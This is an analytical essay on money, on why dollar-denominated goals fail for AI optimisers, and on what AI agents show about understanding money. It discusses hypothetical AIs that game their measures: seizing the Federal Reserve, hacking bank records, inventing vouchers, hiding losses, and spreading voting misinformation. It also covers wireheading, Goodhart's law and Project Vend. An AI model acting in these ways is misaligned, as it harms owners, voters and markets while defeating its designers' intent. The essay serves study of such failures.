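Heyman and Ariely (2004), in *Effort for Payment*, proposed that people paid in cash work in proportion to the amount, while people given a present or nothing work as hard as they would for a friend. If so, a very small payment could get less work than no payment.

In their first experiment, 614 students estimated how likely other students were to help load a sofa into a van. Some read that the helper would get 50 cents or 5 dollars, others that the helper would get a chocolate bar or a box of chocolates, and a control group read nothing about a reward. The students expected less help for 50 cents than for nothing, and the size of the chocolate reward made no significant difference. When the description included the price of the chocolate, their answers resembled those for cash.

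The second experiment measured real effort by having 159 students drag circles across a computer screen for three minutes, a task chosen for its dullness. Those paid 10 cents dragged fewer circles than those who got nothing, while those given five jelly beans dragged about as many as the unpaid group. In the third experiment, 90 students worked on number puzzles, the last of which had no solution. Those promised 50 cents or a "50-cent" chocolate bar gave up sooner than those promised nothing.

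These results are less secure than they once looked. In *Expression of Concern* (2021), Bauer, the journal's editor, and Ariely, one of the original researchers, listed 13 places where the published statistics did not match each other. After recalculation, six results were no longer statistically significant, three in the sofa experiment and three in the puzzle experiment. The conclusions of the circle-dragging experiment still held, but nobody can check them further because Ariely could not find the original data.

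Imada, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Rewarding More Is Better for Soliciting Help, Yet More So for Cash Than for Goods*, repeated the sofa experiment with 2,203 Americans, each of whom read one version. On a scale from 1 to 11, they rated the likelihood of help at 6.15 when the description did not mention payment, 3.63 for 50 cents and 7.15 for 5 dollars. So a tiny cash payment again lowered the rating by a large amount. But the size of the reward also mattered for chocolate, with the rating rising from 5.14 for a bar to 6.31 for a box. Stating the chocolate's price made little difference to how strongly people responded to the size of the reward.

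A second group, of 999 British participants, read all the versions, starting with the one that did not mention payment. They rated help slightly *more* likely for 50 cents (5.35) than when nobody mentioned payment (5.15). People may find 50 cents insulting on its own but better than no payment when they compare the two, though Imada and colleagues note that participants may also have guessed what the study was about.

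The evidence on actual work is also mixed. In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini gave 160 students a flat 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those promised an extra tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those promised nothing extra. However, *What Motivates Effort?* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2017), a much larger comparison of 18 ways of motivating people, found that very low pay did not reduce effort, so we can't conclude that small payments generally make people work less. It is better supported that people respond more strongly to the amount when the reward is cash. In the American sofa study, the amount made a difference of about 3.5 points for cash and 1.2 for chocolate.

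### Prices people refuse to name

Heyman and Ariely took their distinction from the anthropologist Alan Fiske, who thinks people organise their relationships in four basic ways. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) illustrates these with meals. A restaurant expects payment, but a son who asked his mother for the bill after Thanksgiving dinner would hurt her, because families share without keeping accounts. A colleague who cooks dinner expects an invitation in return rather than money. A guest at a presidential dinner owes respect, and neither money nor a return invitation would be appropriate.

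Each of the four kinds of relationship allows a different amount of arithmetic. Sharing requires only knowing who belongs to the group, and authority requires only a ranking. Taking turns requires addition and subtraction, so a member of a car pool who has driven three times when the others have each driven five times owes two drives. Markets also use ratios, which let people compare unlike things. If a new member with a Mercedes offered to drive five-eighths as often as everyone else because her car is more comfortable, the others could easily work out her share, but they would probably take offence. A utility function measured in dollars applies the market's arithmetic to all four relationships.

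Fiske and Tetlock call an explicit comparison taboo when it violates people's convictions about a relationship. A parent who names any price for a child has failed as a parent in other people's eyes. The boundaries differ between cultures. Among the Moose people of Burkina Faso, neighbours would help cultivate a field in return for food or beer and future help, but an offer of wages would insult them. The same people worked for wages when they migrated elsewhere. Most of their evidence consists of examples, and Fiske and Tetlock present their main claims as hypotheses.

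An economist can reply that people make such trade-offs all the time, for instance when they move away from their parents for a better salary. Tetlock's later paper, *Thinking the unthinkable* (2003), supports part of that reply. It reports that people express outrage at trading a sacred value for money but often go along with the trade once someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice between two sacred values. So people who refuse to name a price might still change their decision for some amount. But their refusal does show that asking for the price can damage the relationship, and an observer who inferred the price from people's choices would miss this.

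### One hundred dollars, four ways

Suppose Maria, who owns a café, hands Daniel 100 dollars. The same notes could be payment for painting her kitchen, a wedding gift, a parking fine if he is the clerk who collects fines for the town, or a bribe if he is the inspector who decides whether her kitchen is safe.

| The payment | What it permits | What it obliges | What it signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | Daniel may spend the money as he likes | Daniel must do the painting, and Maria must pay for it | They have a bargain, and are even once both have kept it |
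| Gift | Daniel may spend it, though Maria may hope it goes on the new home | Daniel owes thanks, and perhaps a present at some later date | Maria is fond of him |
| Fine | The town may keep the money, but Maria still may not park there | Maria must pay, and Daniel must pass the money on | Maria broke a rule |
| Bribe | Nothing legitimate, though Maria expects to pass the inspection | Daniel's office requires him to refuse | His judgement is for sale |

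Doubling the sum has a different effect in each case. Two hundred dollars might get a second room painted, but it could embarrass Daniel as a wedding present from a customer he barely knows. Doubling the fine would suggest a more serious offence, and a larger bribe is worse than a smaller one. Refusing the money also means different things. A painter who turns down his wage has done Maria a favour, a groom who returns her present has probably insulted her, and an inspector who refuses her bribe has done his job.

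A bank record of the transfer would not show which kind of payment it was. If Daniel is both the groom and the inspector, Maria could put the notes in a wedding card the week before he inspects her kitchen. To judge whether this is a present or a bribe, somebody would need to know how long they have been friends, what she gives other friends and whether she would have given him the money without the inspection. Maria and Daniel might sincerely disagree about which it was.

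Shops would accept Daniel's 100 dollars in all four cases, so money's dependence on acceptance does not help to tell them apart. Searle's rules would help more if a system applied them to payments as well as to banknotes, since laws and contracts specify fairly well what counts as a wage or a fine. Presents are harder, because Fiske and Tetlock argue that people mostly apply such distinctions by analogy with familiar cases and seldom have a stated rule to consult. A system could therefore explain correctly why shops accept Daniel's money and still be unable to tell whether he should have taken it.

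## How goals written in dollars go wrong

Anyone who tells an AI to make money has to decide what it should count. In the thread under Yudkowsky's essay, Tyler thought counting dollars left little room for doubt, but other readers found ways to satisfy one definition after another. The AI could count the number in an account, Federal Reserve notes, the gold or oil the money could buy, the market value of whatever it holds, or the worth of the company that built it. Any of these works for a person or a simple trading program, but a strong optimiser, meaning one that can find and carry out plans its designers never thought of, can easily satisfy each one and leave its owner no better off.

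### Balances and banknotes

The easiest way to raise the number in an account is to borrow. If an AI borrows a billion dollars and leaves the money in the bank, the balance rises by a billion, even though the AI's owner now owes a billion plus interest. Subtracting debts from the balance would prevent this, but the AI could still break into the bank's computers and change the record, or buy a bank and have it credit the account.

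Inflation can also raise the owner's dollar balance. If the balance goes from $1 million to $5 million while prices rise tenfold, the AI has done five times as well by its own measure, but the owner can buy only half as much as before. One reader replied to Tyler's original comment with a link to an encyclopedia article on hyperinflation.

Counting only genuine Federal Reserve notes would rule out forgeries and altered bank records. A commenter replied that an AI with this goal could do far better by taking control of the Federal Reserve than by running any business, because it could then have notes issued worth 3^^^3 dollars each. That number is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. The commenter added that the AI would keep only as much of the Federal Reserve as the definition required, which might be little more than a name and a printing press.

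These notes would come from the right issuer, so they would meet what Hindriks calls the base rule for dollars. But bakers would not sell bread for them, because they would not expect the cobbler to accept them. The AI would have produced more dollars than anyone in history, and in doing so destroyed the acceptance that made dollars worth having.

### Gold, oil and vouchers

Tyler responded to the point about inflation by arguing that wealth is a measure of access to resources, so a designer who doesn't trust the currency can measure wealth in gold, silver or barrels of oil instead. He also rejected the comparison with happiness: "Unlike human happiness, wealth is easy to measure, and difficult to counterfeit."

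The commenter who had proposed seizing the Federal Reserve answered with the example of an oil bank. The AI sets up a bank that issues vouchers, each exchangeable for a barrel of oil, and owns far more vouchers than the bank has barrels. Tyler objected that the vouchers would be worthless and that everyone, including the AI, would realise this. The commenter replied that the bank stands ready to exchange any particular voucher for oil, so a utility function that values items individually can give every voucher the full market price.

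Suppose the bank has 1,000 barrels and the AI holds a million vouchers. Anybody who tests a single voucher will get a barrel for it. A utility function that values the vouchers one at a time and adds up the results arrives at a million barrels, although all the vouchers together can never bring in more than 1,000. Tyler is right about what would happen if the AI tried to sell them to people who knew how many there were. But the AI doesn't have to sell them, because it gets its utility from holding them. (Ordinary banks also owe their customers more cash than they keep, and this causes no trouble as long as the customers don't all ask for it at once.)

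Measuring wealth by the gold it could buy has a simpler weakness, which is that the AI can raise the measure by making gold cheaper. At 100 dollars a gram, an owner with 1 million dollars could buy 10,000 grams. If the AI spreads a convincing rumour that gold causes a skin disease, and the price falls to 1 dollar, the same money could buy a million grams. The owner gains only the ability to buy more gold, which few other people now want.

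A basket of many goods would be harder to manipulate than a single price, but the commenter pointed out that some goods are no longer available. For example, no new Van Gogh paintings can be made, so if the basket includes one, the designer has to decide how the measure should work when no owner is willing to sell.

Another reader considered an AI that maximises stocks of resources instead of prices. It might cut down all the trees for lumber and turn all the animals into oil, even if technology had made both unnecessary. A cleverer designer might have it make useful products and distribute them in the amounts people want. The AI might then make a product that causes cancer, because it didn't know that people object to cancer. The reader concluded that an AI can safely produce wealth only if it knows what people want as well as they do, and that people might as well ask such an AI directly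 for what they want.

This conclusion seems hasty, because a designer could forbid products that cause cancer without describing everything else that people value, and consumer law already does roughly that. But each prohibition covers only a danger that somebody has anticipated, and a strong optimiser is useful largely because it finds things that people haven't thought of.

### What a large holding is worth

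The commenter also compared the vouchers to the gold in Fort Knox, the American government's bullion store. Selling all of that gold would make the price plunge, so the government could not raise the amount people sometimes calculate by multiplying the number of ounces by the market price.

A small example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an AI holds 1,000 units of something with a quoted price of 100, and each sale lowers the price by 0.05. An accountant who uses the quoted price will book the holding at 100,000. The first unit does sell for 100, but the second sells for 99.95 and the last for 50.05. Selling *n* units (up to 2,000, after which the price is zero) brings in

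100*n* − 0.025*n*(*n* − 1),

which comes to 75,025 for 1,000 units. A quarter of the booked value was never available.

| Units held | Value at the quoted price | What they would fetch |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 998 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 9,753 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 75,025 |
| 2,000 | 200,000 | 100,050 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,050 |

The quoted price is accurate to within a fraction of a per cent for a small investor, but it overstates what an AI could get for the 10,000 units it has accumulated by a factor of ten. The last 8,000 units have added nothing that the owner could spend, yet an AI whose goal is market value will go on accumulating them.

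The AI can also change the quoted price directly. Suppose it holds 1,000 units of an asset and buys one more for $1,000 from a company it controls. If the market takes its price from the latest trade, the AI's 1,001 units are now valued at $1,000 each, or just over $1 million in total. The trade costs the AI nothing because it controls the company it paid. Many countries forbid such sham trades, but a goal defined only by market value does not rule them out.

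Tyler had started with the value of the company that builds the AI. The usual way to value a listed company is to multiply the share price by the number of shares, so the same sham trade would work. The company could also raise the total legally by selling new shares. If it is worth 10 billion dollars and sells new shares for another 10 billion, it is then worth about 20 billion, but each original share is worth the same as before. Measuring the value of a single share would stop this, but the AI could still raise the share price by hiding losses from investors or by selling something that slowly poisons customers, some of whom may be shareholders.

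### Wireheading and counterfeit utility

Tyler called the oil bank an example of "the wirehead fallacy framed in economic terms". Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* traces the word "wirehead" to 1950s experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward centres of their own brains. The rats pressed it without rest, lost interest in food and sleep, and died early. An AI wireheads if it tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing what the signal was meant to reward. The fallacy, in Tyler's view, was to assume that a machine built to create wealth would merely push up a counter that represents wealth.

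He was relying on an argument that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro made in *The basic AI drives* (2008). Omohundro expected almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification and their ways of measuring utility from corruption. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a chess-playing robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility function is the number in the register, the robot has no reason to play chess, since it can increase the number directly. Omohundro thought the problem disappears if the utility function refers to what the designer wants to happen in the world.

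Suppose the robot can either play 1,000 games, of which it expects to win 600, or spend the same time adding a million to the register. A robot that values the register will tamper with it, because that increases the total more than 600 wins would. If the robot instead values games won, it will use its world model to predict that tampering wins no games, and so it will play. It will also try to stop anyone else from corrupting the register, because it needs an accurate record to plan well.

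Wireheading has happened in a real program. Eurisko, an AI system from the 1970s, could modify its own rules and rated each one by how often it had contributed to a good result. One new rule only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers. Omohundro recounts that this rule earned a very high rating because it seemed to be partly responsible for everything that happened in the system.

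Later work mostly kept the distinction between valuing a signal and valuing the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* contrasts reinforcement learners, which try only to maximise the reward they expect and may tamper with it, with future systems whose utility functions would assign value to states of affairs. Ring and Orseau had found that reinforcement learners would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent choose what its own sensors report. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gave examples of agents that would not use it, because their utility functions refer to their world models. Hibbard thought he had avoided methamphetamine addiction for the same reason, since he could use his model of the world to predict what the drug would do to him.

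Yampolskiy was less confident, concluding that wireheading remained unsolved for rational, self-improving systems above a certain level of ability. Omohundro's argument depends on the designers putting the right thing into the utility function and on the system representing it correctly. The argument shows that a system with such a goal would have no incentive to wirehead, but not how to build one.

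Even a system that never wireheads can pursue the wrong thing. The chess robot could leave its register alone and build a thousand weak opponents that resign on the first move. These would count as real wins under the rules of chess, but its designer would not have wanted them. The oil bank is a failure of this kind. The commenter made this point to Tyler, replying that the AI was not adjusting a reward counter and that the example merely described a utility function that failed to capture what its designers wanted.

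Money makes this mistake particularly easy because it consists largely of records that institutions keep. In chess, a designer can avoid one obvious trap by making the goal refer to games in the world instead of a number inside the machine. A bank balance is already in the world, but it is also a number in the bank's computer. If an AI's goal is to make that number larger, it can break into the bank and change it, and it will be correct that it has achieved its goal.

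Tyler also quoted Omohundro's prediction that AIs will try to prevent "counterfeit utility", meaning anything that raises a system's measure of success without the success itself. Omohundro's example is money, which plays the role of utility in a market economy because high payments are associated with results that society wants. This creates pressure to counterfeit it. Society responds with tokens that are hard to copy, such as precious coins, intricately printed paper and cryptographically protected data, and with police who pursue counterfeiters. The counterfeiters then improve their methods. Omohundro expected AIs to need similar internal defences, perhaps a police force or an immune system, to protect their measurements from their own parts.

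The commenter replied that a system identifies counterfeits by its current utility function. If that function is not what the designers wanted, protecting it doesn't help them. The AI that has seized the Federal Reserve would presumably reject forged notes, and it might guard its printing press better than any government has, but its own notes would still be useless to everyone else. In an economy that relies on money to reward useful work, those notes are counterfeit utility, but the AI has no reason to treat them as counterfeit.

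### When a rough measure is good enough

In his last reply, Tyler questioned whether the measure had to be precise. He thought the number of grams of gold one could buy would work pretty well. He said a more serious measure would use a portfolio of chemical elements, space and energy, in proportion to what someone expected to need, and the exact weights would matter relatively little. He asked how much anyone would care about ending up with slightly more gold than they could use if they were still a billionaire.

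This is a strong reply because owners can trade. Suppose the owner of a billion dollars wants half of it in gold and half in other materials, but a badly weighted measure leads the AI to buy only gold. The owner can then exchange half the gold for the other materials. If trading costs 1 per cent, the mistake costs 5 million dollars, or 0.5 per cent of the fortune. Even a large error in the weights does little harm as long as there are other people to trade with and prices stay roughly where they were.

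Tyler could also point out that people already rely on rough measures. Companies pursue profits that their accountants calculate from estimates, and much of what they sell is useful. The objections in the thread applied only to a machine that could take over a central bank, whereas Tyler had begun with early AIs and stock-picking programs. Also, nobody can measure happiness as easily as they can weigh a bar of gold.

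But the reply assumes that the AI barely changes the market. In the example of the falling price, the same rule gave a value that was almost exactly right for 10 units and many times too high for 10,000. A program that trades small amounts or runs a small shop may never affect the market enough to make its measure unreliable. But an AI that turned every accessible resource into gold would leave the billionaire with nobody to trade with and nothing to buy.

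So Tyler's reply and the objections to it can both be right, because they apply to different amounts of optimisation. His portfolio is a good goal for a system that can only buy and sell at prices it hardly affects, while the objections apply to a system that can change the prices, the vouchers or the central bank. The remaining disagreement is about how much power such a system will have, and whether its owners will notice in time that the measure has stopped working.

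### Goodhart's law

Economists had met this problem in monetary policy decades earlier. In the 1970s, monetarists argued that the amount of money in an economy strongly influences prices over longer periods, which suggested that a government could control inflation by controlling the money supply. The British economist Charles Goodhart discussed such targets at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975 and suggested that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, Goodhart regarded this as a throwaway remark. It became known as Goodhart's law, and the popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

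Suppose a central bank counts cash and ordinary deposits as money and finds that prices tend to follow the total. It then limits ordinary deposits to hold prices down. Commercial banks respond by offering a new kind of account that the central bank doesn't count, and customers can pay for things with it just as well. The total stays on target, but prices rise anyway because people now accept as money something the official definition leaves out.

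A regularity can also fail when nobody is trying to get round it. Sales of wedding rings might predict births for years, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve little, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) applies the idea to optimisation in general. It distinguishes several ways a metric that is useful for improving a system can become useless or harmful when people or machines optimise for it too strongly. A simple calculation shows how this can happen even when the metric is accurate for nearly every plan.

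Suppose an AI considers plans for making money and chooses the one with the highest measured profit. For 9,999 plans out of 10,000, the measure is close to the truth. The remaining plan is a trick, like the oil bank, with a huge measured profit and no real one. If the AI examines *N* plans at random, the probability that it finds at least one trick is

1 − 0.9999^*N*.

With 10 plans, the chance of finding at least one trick is about 0.1 per cent. With 10,000 plans it is about 63 per cent, and with 100,000 it is more than 99.99 per cent. Since a trick always has the highest measured profit, the AI chooses one if it finds any. At first, searching more widely helps the owner, because the best of 100 honest plans is usually better than the best of 10. But a wide enough search will almost certainly find a trick, and the owner will then get nothing.

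Blocking some of the tricks may not help much. If there are ten kinds, each as rare as the one above, and the designers block nine, an AI that examines 100,000 plans will still almost certainly find the tenth. Restricting what the AI can do is more promising. A program that can only choose which of 500 listed shares to buy cannot seize the Federal Reserve, however many portfolios it compares. This is another reason Tyler's stock-picking programs are a poor guide to what a less restricted system would do with the same goal.

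### Grades and votes

Grades affect funding and jobs, so students have reason to seek the grade itself. Yampolskiy lists bribing teachers, breaking into school computers and copying from better students as ways to get it. When schools tied teachers' pay to their students' test results, some teachers joined in the cheating.

A student can also weaken the connection between grades and knowledge without cheating. Suppose a course has 200 topics, each of which takes an hour to learn, and the exam covers 20 of them. A student who spends 100 hours on topics chosen at random will know half the course and score about 50 per cent. A student who correctly guesses the 20 topics from past papers can score 100 per cent after 20 hours while knowing a tenth of the course. An AI tutor meant to raise grades would therefore do best to become very good at predicting exams, and employers who relied on the grades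 would learn more about how well the tutor predicts exams than about what the student knows.

Breaking into the school's computer is like altering a bank record, because the new grade wasn't produced in the way the rules require. Predicting the exam is more like printing notes at the captured Federal Reserve, because the grade is formally valid but no longer has the value people expect. Schools can address the first problem with better security. To address the second, they have to change the exam, and the tutor can then start predicting the new one.

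A goal of winning votes has similar problems. Suppose 1,000 people plan to vote and 400 of them support a certain party. An AI told to maximise the party's share could try to persuade some of the other 600. It might find it easier to stop 300 of them from voting by spreading false information about where to vote. The party would then have 400 votes out of 700, or 57 per cent instead of 40, without changing anybody's mind. If the goal were the number of votes instead of the share, this plan would gain nothing, but the AI could still buy votes or promise different things to different voters.

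Unlike grades, votes decide something as well as provide information. An undeserved grade leaves the student as ignorant as before, but a party that wins by misleading voters still governs if officials and courts accept the result. Election rules are therefore often designed to make it harder to obtain votes dishonestly. With a secret ballot, for example, somebody who buys a vote can't easily check that the seller delivered it. A strong optimiser would treat such a rule as an obstacle unless its goal also referred to what elections are for.

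## What counts as understanding money, and what AI systems show

The imagined AI that seizes the Federal Reserve and prints notes nobody wants may fully understand money. Existing AI systems are more useful for finding out what machines understand about it. AI agents already trade with each other, keep deposits in simulated banks and run shops. Whether this counts as understanding money depends on what "understanding" means, and the word has at least four possible meanings here.

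| Level | What the system can do | Behaviour that would suggest it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using a token for reward | Hand over a token and get something it wants | It keeps tokens and trades them when it is hungry |
| 2. Predicting what a token buys | Anticipate prices and adjust to them | It buys more of a food when the food gets cheaper |
| 3. Predicting what happens when acceptance fails | Anticipate who will refuse a token that has not physically changed | It spends a note before shops stop taking it |
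| 4. Taking part in the practice | Have the rights and duties that come with payments, and act on them | It repays what it owes, and others can hold it to account if it doesn't |

On the evening of 8 November 2016, the Indian government announced that its 500- and 1,000-rupee notes, about 86 per cent of the country's cash by value, would stop being legal tender at midnight. The notes did not physically change, and people could still deposit them at a bank until the end of December. Someone who knew only that 500 rupees bought lunch would have made poor predictions about the next day. With an understanding of what the notes' value depended on, they could have predicted that restaurants would refuse the notes, queues would form at banks, and people with more notes than they could account for would offer them to others at a discount.

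When the baker decides whether to accept a token, a system at the first two levels can assume the cobbler will accept it, because the cobbler always has. At the third level, the system has to represent that the cobbler's willingness depends on what people expect of each other and can disappear suddenly.

Knowing more about money does not by itself make someone a participant in the practice. A foreign economist can predict a currency's collapse without owning any of it or owing anybody anything. A seven-year-old who borrows 50 pence from her sister, and knows she has to give it back, takes part in lending even if she has no idea what a bank run is. People who think understanding is the ability to predict will regard the fourth level as a question about status, not understanding. On Searle's view, by contrast, a system that could predict everything about debts but saw no reason to pay one would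 not understand what a debt is.

### Monkeys and children

Capuchin monkeys appear to reach the second level, predicting what a token buys. In a study published in 2006, Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos gave captive capuchins small metal discs, which they could trade with an experimenter for food. The researchers then made one food cheaper, so that a disc bought more of it, and adjusted the monkeys' budgets to let them still afford what they had been buying. The monkeys shifted towards the cheaper food. An animal that had learned only that discs bring food would have had no reason to change its diet.

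It does not support the third. The experimenters kept accepting the discs, so the monkeys never had to consider what a disc would be worth if people stopped accepting it. If the experimenters had refused the discs, the monkeys would presumably have given up after a few attempts, but they could have done that without anticipating the refusal.

Children come to understand money gradually. The Italian psychologists Anna Emilia Berti and Anna Silvia Bombi questioned children between about three and eight years old and found that the youngest did not connect shopping with paying. Slightly older children knew that customers have to pay but thought that any coin would buy anything. Later they realised that some coins were not enough, then insisted that customers pay the exact price, and only after that understood change. The psychologist Gustav Jahoda found that many children in Glasgow did not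 realise until they were about ten that shopkeepers have to charge more for goods than they paid for them.

Children take part in paying before they can predict much about it. A four-year-old hands over a coin because that is what people do in shops, and adults correct her if she takes the sweets without paying. A system that learns from text may instead be able to explain hyperinflation before it has ever paid for anything.

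### Learning about institutions from text

Some researchers doubt that a system could learn what money is from text alone. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them, and these intentions usually concern something outside language. They argue that a system trained only on text is given the expressions but not the intentions, so it cannot learn how the two are related.

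In their example, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and eventually cuts in and impersonates one of the islanders. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander says that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected any word with a bear or a stick.

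Institutions are a hard case for this argument because they consist so largely of language. Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, accept the argument and acknowledge the difficulty. Following Searle, they point out that people create institutions partly by writing constitutions, swearing oaths and issuing rulings. On their account, text therefore leaves out something that nobody could see or touch. When a judge sentences someone to ten years, the words bind because of who says them and with what authority, while a stranger could type the same words on an internet forum with no effect. A language model learns from both texts in the same way, by predicting the next piece of text, and Ceresa and Ceresa conclude that this kind of training cannot teach a model the difference.

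That conclusion seems too strong. Even if the two statements are worded identically, people write different things after them. A sentence passed in court leads to appeals, prison records and newspaper reports, while the forum post leads to other forum posts. A model that tracked who was speaking would predict the later text better, so training somewhat favours doing so.

Suppose the two islanders agree to take turns staying awake to watch for ships, and keep count over the cable of who owes whom a night. This debt consists almost entirely of what they have said to each other, so the octopus could learn the count. If the islanders had ever quarrelled about a missed night, it could also learn that the one who missed it has to apologise and offer an extra night, and that the arrangement breaks down after enough missed nights. It could learn all this without knowing what a ship looks like.

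Now the octopus cuts in and promises, in one islander's name, to take tonight's watch. The other islander goes to sleep. Nobody has actually promised anything, since the named islander knows nothing about it and the octopus can't keep watch. When an institution is made of words, then, the octopus could learn from text to predict what happens when people stop honouring the arrangement. But even a fuller grasp of meaning would not make it a party to the arrangement. It would have to introduce itself, and the islanders would have to decide whether to rely on it.

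The argument also applies less directly to current chatbots than to the octopus, because companies train them on people's ratings of their answers, and often on images and the results of actions, as well as on text. They can also answer the question about the bear quite sensibly. This makes Bender and Koller's definition of meaning a poor guide to what such systems will be able to do, although it does not refute the definition.

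### Agents that learned to trade

Several groups have built artificial economies in which trade appears without anyone programming the individual trades. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train agents in a simulated world called Fruit Market. The agents started with no knowledge of what their actions did or that the other moving objects were agents with their own goals. They learned to produce goods, barter them and consume the ones they preferred.

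When Johanson and colleagues changed the supply of a good or the demand for it, the agents' prices mostly moved in the direction that economics textbooks predict. Prices also came to differ between places, depending on which goods were plentiful there, and some agents began carrying goods from where they were cheap to where they were expensive. These agents were accepting goods because somebody else would want them, the habit from which Menger thought money arose.

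These results support the first level, and the travelling merchants' behaviour fits the second. But the agents had no money. Their goods were worth something to whoever consumed them, so they had no token that could become worthless if everybody refused it. The agents learned that trading benefited them, but the designers decided what counted as an offer and how an exchange took place. The designers also found that changing the bartering actions could help trade emerge or prevent it.

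Other simulations do produce something like money. *Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) reviews models based on Kiyotaki and Wright's work, in which one good comes to serve as a means of exchange. The review objects that these models treat money as only a means of exchange, and that currencies with no other use fit awkwardly into them. It also finds little in them about institutions. An agent in such a model that accepts shells because other agents do has learned something about acceptance, but nothing about debts, issuers or courts.

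Payments play a different part in *Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026), where groups of language-model agents solve problems by bidding for the right to act. At each step, the agents that judge themselves relevant bid, and the highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it. The agent that acts when the group earns a reward keeps that reward.

Suppose one agent bids 3 and writes a plan, and a second agent then bids 5, carries out the plan and earns a reward of 10. The first agent pays 3 to the system and receives 5, so it gains 2. The second pays 5 and receives 10, so it gains 5. If the plan had been useless and nobody had bid to continue from it, the first agent would have lost 3. The system removes agents that go bankrupt and makes altered copies of rich ones, so money flows back to agents whose work others can build on.

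In the best run, a population of agents using a small model, each limited to short outputs, went from solving 15.9 per cent of a set of mathematics problems to 57.0 per cent. The same model working alone without the limit solved 51.9 per cent. The size of the payments also mattered. When Qi and colleagues changed the rewards or the rent that agents paid, the best result fell to between 44 and 47 per cent.

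But the agents don't decide what to pay. The system gives each new agent a bid slightly higher than its competitors' bids, to make sure it gets a turn, and then never changes it. An agent cannot withhold a payment, save up or refuse money, and the designers switched payments off during the final tests. It is therefore doubtful whether the system reaches even the first level. Its money helps the designers choose between agents, and the agents don't need to represent what the money is for.

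### When people stop accepting

A bank run is a closer test of the third level, because a deposit is safe only while enough other depositors leave their money in the bank. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, 2026) simulated a bank with fifteen depositors, played by copies of the same language model. In each of twelve rounds, every depositor gave a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation used that probability to decide whether it did. The bank paid withdrawals out of cash and then by selling assets at a discount, so each withdrawal left it weaker. The depositors could see the bank's finances one round late but couldn't talk to each other.

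In one simulation, a bank would have survived if its depositors had kept their money in it. It failed in 77 per cent of runs across seven models, and in every run for four of those models. In a similar simulation with lenders deciding whether to renew a company's loans, 83 per cent of runs ended in default.

Withdrawing can be sensible, so the models' withdrawals do not show that they failed to understand banks. Suppose a depositor can take out 100 now, or wait and get 110 if the bank survives and 40 if it fails. Waiting is better only if the chance of survival is above about 86 per cent. A depositor who is 80 per cent sure the bank will survive should therefore withdraw, and if everybody reasons like this the bank will fail. The models may have brought down the bank because they foresaw what the other depositors would do.

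They may also have reacted to a falling number without thinking about the other depositors. In a further experiment, depositors could form coalitions whose members promised to stay and could see how much money the others had committed. Only 26 per cent of these runs ended in failure, which looks like a response to information about other people's intentions. However, the simulation also locked the members' money in place, so some of the improvement would have happened whatever they believed. Fu and colleagues were studying how to keep financial systems stable, and their results are suggestive evidence for the third level, not a clean test of it. Also, a bank run breaks the bank's promise to pay out dollars, but the dollars themselves are still good.

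A cleaner test would use an invented currency, so that a model couldn't rely on training data about India or Zimbabwe. For example, islanders might pay each other in blue glass beads, which the harbour master issues and accepts for mooring fees. The tester would change one fact at a time and ask the model what would happen.

| What changes | What a system should predict |
|---|---|
| Everything comes to cost twice as much | People still accept beads, but each buys half as much |
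| The harbour master announces that beads will stop counting next month | People hurry to spend them or pay fees early, and traders begin to refuse them before the deadline |
| A ship's cook makes perfect copies that nobody notices | The copies circulate like real beads, until someone finds out and the last holders lose |
| Traders stop taking beads, but the harbour master still does | Boat owners still want them, and other people sell them to boat owners |

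The first change requires only the second level, since acceptance stays the same. The others require the system to know who accepts the beads and why. A current language model would very probably get all of them right, because people have written so much about money. But a system can explain a bank run correctly and still cause one, so it is useful that the bank experiment involves acting on such knowledge.

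A test of what payments mean could work the same way. The tester would keep Maria's 100 dollars, the wedding card and the friendship with Daniel the same, and change only whether he was due to inspect her kitchen the following week. A system that gave the same answer in both cases would have represented the amount but missed the possible bribe.

### Running a shop

The best record of what language models do with money over long periods comes from shops they have run. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let one of its Claude models run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, supplied the equipment and the labour. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, but the shop lost money. The customers were mostly Anthropic staff and kept trying to trick the agent.

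In a second phase, newer models ran the shop with better tools, supervised by an AI "chief executive" called Seymour Cash. The shop expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The AI chief executive seems to have helped less. It approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

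The mistakes from both phases have very different causes, and only one of those below is about money in a narrow sense.

| What the agents did | What they got wrong | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Told customers to pay into a Venmo account that did not exist | Where the money had to go | Money |
| Passed up $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online | An obvious profit | Business judgement |
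| Sold metal cubes for less than they had cost | The shop's own costs | Business judgement |
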